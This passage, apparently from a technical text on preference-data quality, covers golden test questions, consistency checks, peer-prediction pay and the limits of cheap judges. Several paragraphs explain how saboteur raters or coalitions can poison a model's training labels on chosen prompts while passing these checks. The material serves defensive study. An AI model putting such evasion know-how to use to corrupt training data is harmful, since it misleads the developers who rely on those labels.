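A more forgiving approach is to mix questions with known answers into the ordinary work and remove raters who get too many wrong. With 28 such questions and a pass mark of 19, a rater who guesses has a 4.4% chance of passing, and one who is right 80% of the time has a 3.9% chance of failing. Reducing both errors to about 1% takes roughly 50 questions. All raters can answer the same questions, so the expert labels them only once.

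The number of questions needed rises quickly when the answers are less clear. If the expert and an honest rater both follow the Bradley–Terry model, they agree 79% of the time at a gap of 2 but only 61% of the time at a gap of 1. Distinguishing a rater who agrees 61% of the time from one who guesses takes about 230 questions.

Raters who guess only some of the time are even harder to detect. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how well the best possible test could distinguish a fully careful rater from one who sometimes guesses. On three of their four datasets, even a tester who knew the true preference probabilities would need 100 to 500 labels per rater to get the errors down to a reasonable level. If a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert would have to check a large part of that work. The fourth dataset had clearer preferences and needed far fewer labels.

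An alternative is to give raters some of the same comparisons twice and check whether they repeat their answers. This requires no expert and doesn't penalise unusual tastes. It can detect guessing, but not a saboteur who always chooses the worse response, because that rater's answers would be consistent.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that good test questions need clear answers and should look like ordinary work. They propose choosing the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident, then having experts filter them. In most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth. But a reward model that learned from student doctors could be confidently wrong about headaches.

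They also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on the research platform Prolific. Some test questions were ordinary comparisons with clear answers, and others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary comparisons were better at separating annotators who were accurate on the rest of their work from those who were not. Raters who can recognise test questions can be careful only on those, and a small set of test questions makes this easier because raters can share the answers.

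*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check people who label while using a chatbot, without any expert labels. The method shows each user responses from two models, one of which is known to be better, and treats a preference for the better model as a sign of careful labelling. This works on average, although the weaker model will sometimes give the better response.

Raters who misbehave only on chosen prompts can pass all of these tests. If a coalition targets a group that makes up 1% of prompts, 28 randomly chosen test questions will include none from that group 75% of the time. Even if one question does come from the group, a single wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. The expert would need 500 random test questions to get an average of five from the group. Choosing only clear comparisons doesn't help if the coalition targets close ones. Five clear questions from the group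 may be enough, but the expert would first need a reason to suspect that group.

### Paying for careful work

Test results can also determine pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues study a bonus for everyone who passes. As the number of test questions grows, the result depends less on luck, so raters can reduce their effort and still score just above the pass mark. The company can raise the mark, but raters will adjust again. The uncertainty about who passes would fall exponentially with the number of questions n if raters didn't adjust their effort, but because they do, it falls only as 1/√(n log n). Four times as many questions therefore reduce it by a factor of about 2.3.

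Pay that rises steadily with the score works better in theory, because every correct answer increases the rater's pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the company's loss from being unable to observe effort then falls as 1/n, and that no other payment scheme improves on this rate.

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to those of other raters, so it needs no expert labels. In many such schemes, honesty maximizes a rater's score only on average, but a rater who needs a certain score to earn a bonus may care more about the chance of reaching it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a scheme for yes-or-no answers in which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) proves a similar result for rankings, where each rater's pay depends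 on how many pairs of items they put in the same order as one randomly chosen other rater.

These payments give careless raters a reason to try harder, but they do much less to deter a saboteur who cares more about corrupting the model than money. Student doctors who share a misconception would also earn more by agreeing with each other than by finding out what the expert thinks.

### Vetting the raters or fitting the adapter

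Every expert label used to test raters is unavailable for fitting the adapter. In the clinic example, the adapter had about 300 labels, 100 for each group of patients.

Suppose 20% of the proxy raters answer by tossing a coin. The pooled preferences for the blood test move from 10%, 20% and 90% to 18%, 26% and 82%. The groups remain distinct, but the adapter can't go above 82%, so it misses the expert's 90% by 8 points however many expert labels it gets. Spending 28 of the 300 expert labels on a test shared by all raters is worthwhile, because it could remove almost all the coin-tossers and would raise the adapter's standard error only from 3.0 to about 3.2 points. Checking 28 of each rater's own labels would require 2,800 expert labels for 100 raters, far more than the 300 available.

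The choice of test questions matters even more than their number, because the honest students often disagree with the expert.

| Test questions about | Student agrees with expert | Coin-tosser agrees with expert |
|---|---|---|
| Morning headache | 18% | 50% |
| Sprained wrist | 74% | 50% |
| Unexplained weight loss | 82% | 50% |
| All three equally | 58% | 50% |

A test about headaches would remove the honest students and keep the coin-tossers. A test that covers all three complaints equally would need about 420 questions to tell the two groups apart, which is more than the adapter's whole budget. If the test left out headaches, about 30 questions would be enough. The expert should therefore test raters on things they ought to know and leave their expected misconceptions to the adapter.

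This leaves headaches unchecked. The raters in the earlier example who merged headaches with sprained wrists, by always voting for the blood test on headaches, would pass a test about wrists and weight loss. They would also do better than the students on a test about headaches, so no score for agreement with the expert will identify them. A better check is whether the pooled preferences still separate groups that the expert treats differently. Expert labels on randomly chosen prompts can be used both for this check and to help fit the adapter. Labels chosen because their answers are obvious can't help fit the adapter well, since they would make the expert seem more certain than she is.

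### Why cheap judges save at most half the labels in evaluation

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, reach a much less hopeful conclusion about cheap judgements than Zhu and colleagues. They consider a developer who wants to know how often a model's answers are correct. A cheap judge scores many answers and an expert scores a few. The developer corrects the judge's average score by the average difference between the judge's and the expert's scores on the answers both scored.

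Even with unlimited scores from the judge, this method is at most as accurate as using 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many expert labels without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the expert's scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better if it ignores the content of the questions. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the expert no more often than the model is correct, so the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

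The saving in expert labels is often smaller. Suppose a model is correct 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 89% of its correct answers and rejects half of its wrong ones. The judge agrees with the expert 85% of the time, but 1,000 expert labels plus unlimited judge scores are only as useful as about 1,120 expert labels alone. In tests with language models as judges, the possible saving rarely exceeded a factor of two, except when strong models judged much weaker ones. The theorem also applies to crowd workers. A larger saving is possible when judging an answer is much easier than producing it.

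This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' result, because the two papers measure savings on different tasks. Dorner and colleagues estimate a single average. Random expert labels are enough to estimate it without any knowledge of how questions resemble one another, so a judge can help only by predicting the expert's individual scores. Zhu and colleagues want to learn what to do for every prompt, which mostly requires finding out which prompts belong together.

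Both situations occur in the clinic. Student labels can save many expert labels while the learner is working out the groups. Once the learner knows the groups, it still has to estimate how often the expert orders a blood test for each. If votes within a group differ only by chance, a student's vote on one headache patient doesn't help predict the expert's vote on that patient any better than the group alone does. The correlation within the group is then zero, so student labels can't reduce the 100 expert labels the learner needs. The large saving also depends on structural conditions that bad raters can break, while the limit of Dorner and colleagues holds even when those conditions fail.

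This limit applies to checking the finished policy. If the expert would accept about 90% of the policy's advice, measuring that rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 225 new expert labels. If the policy is better than the proxy raters, as the adapter is meant to make it, using the raters' judgements could at best halve that number, to 113.
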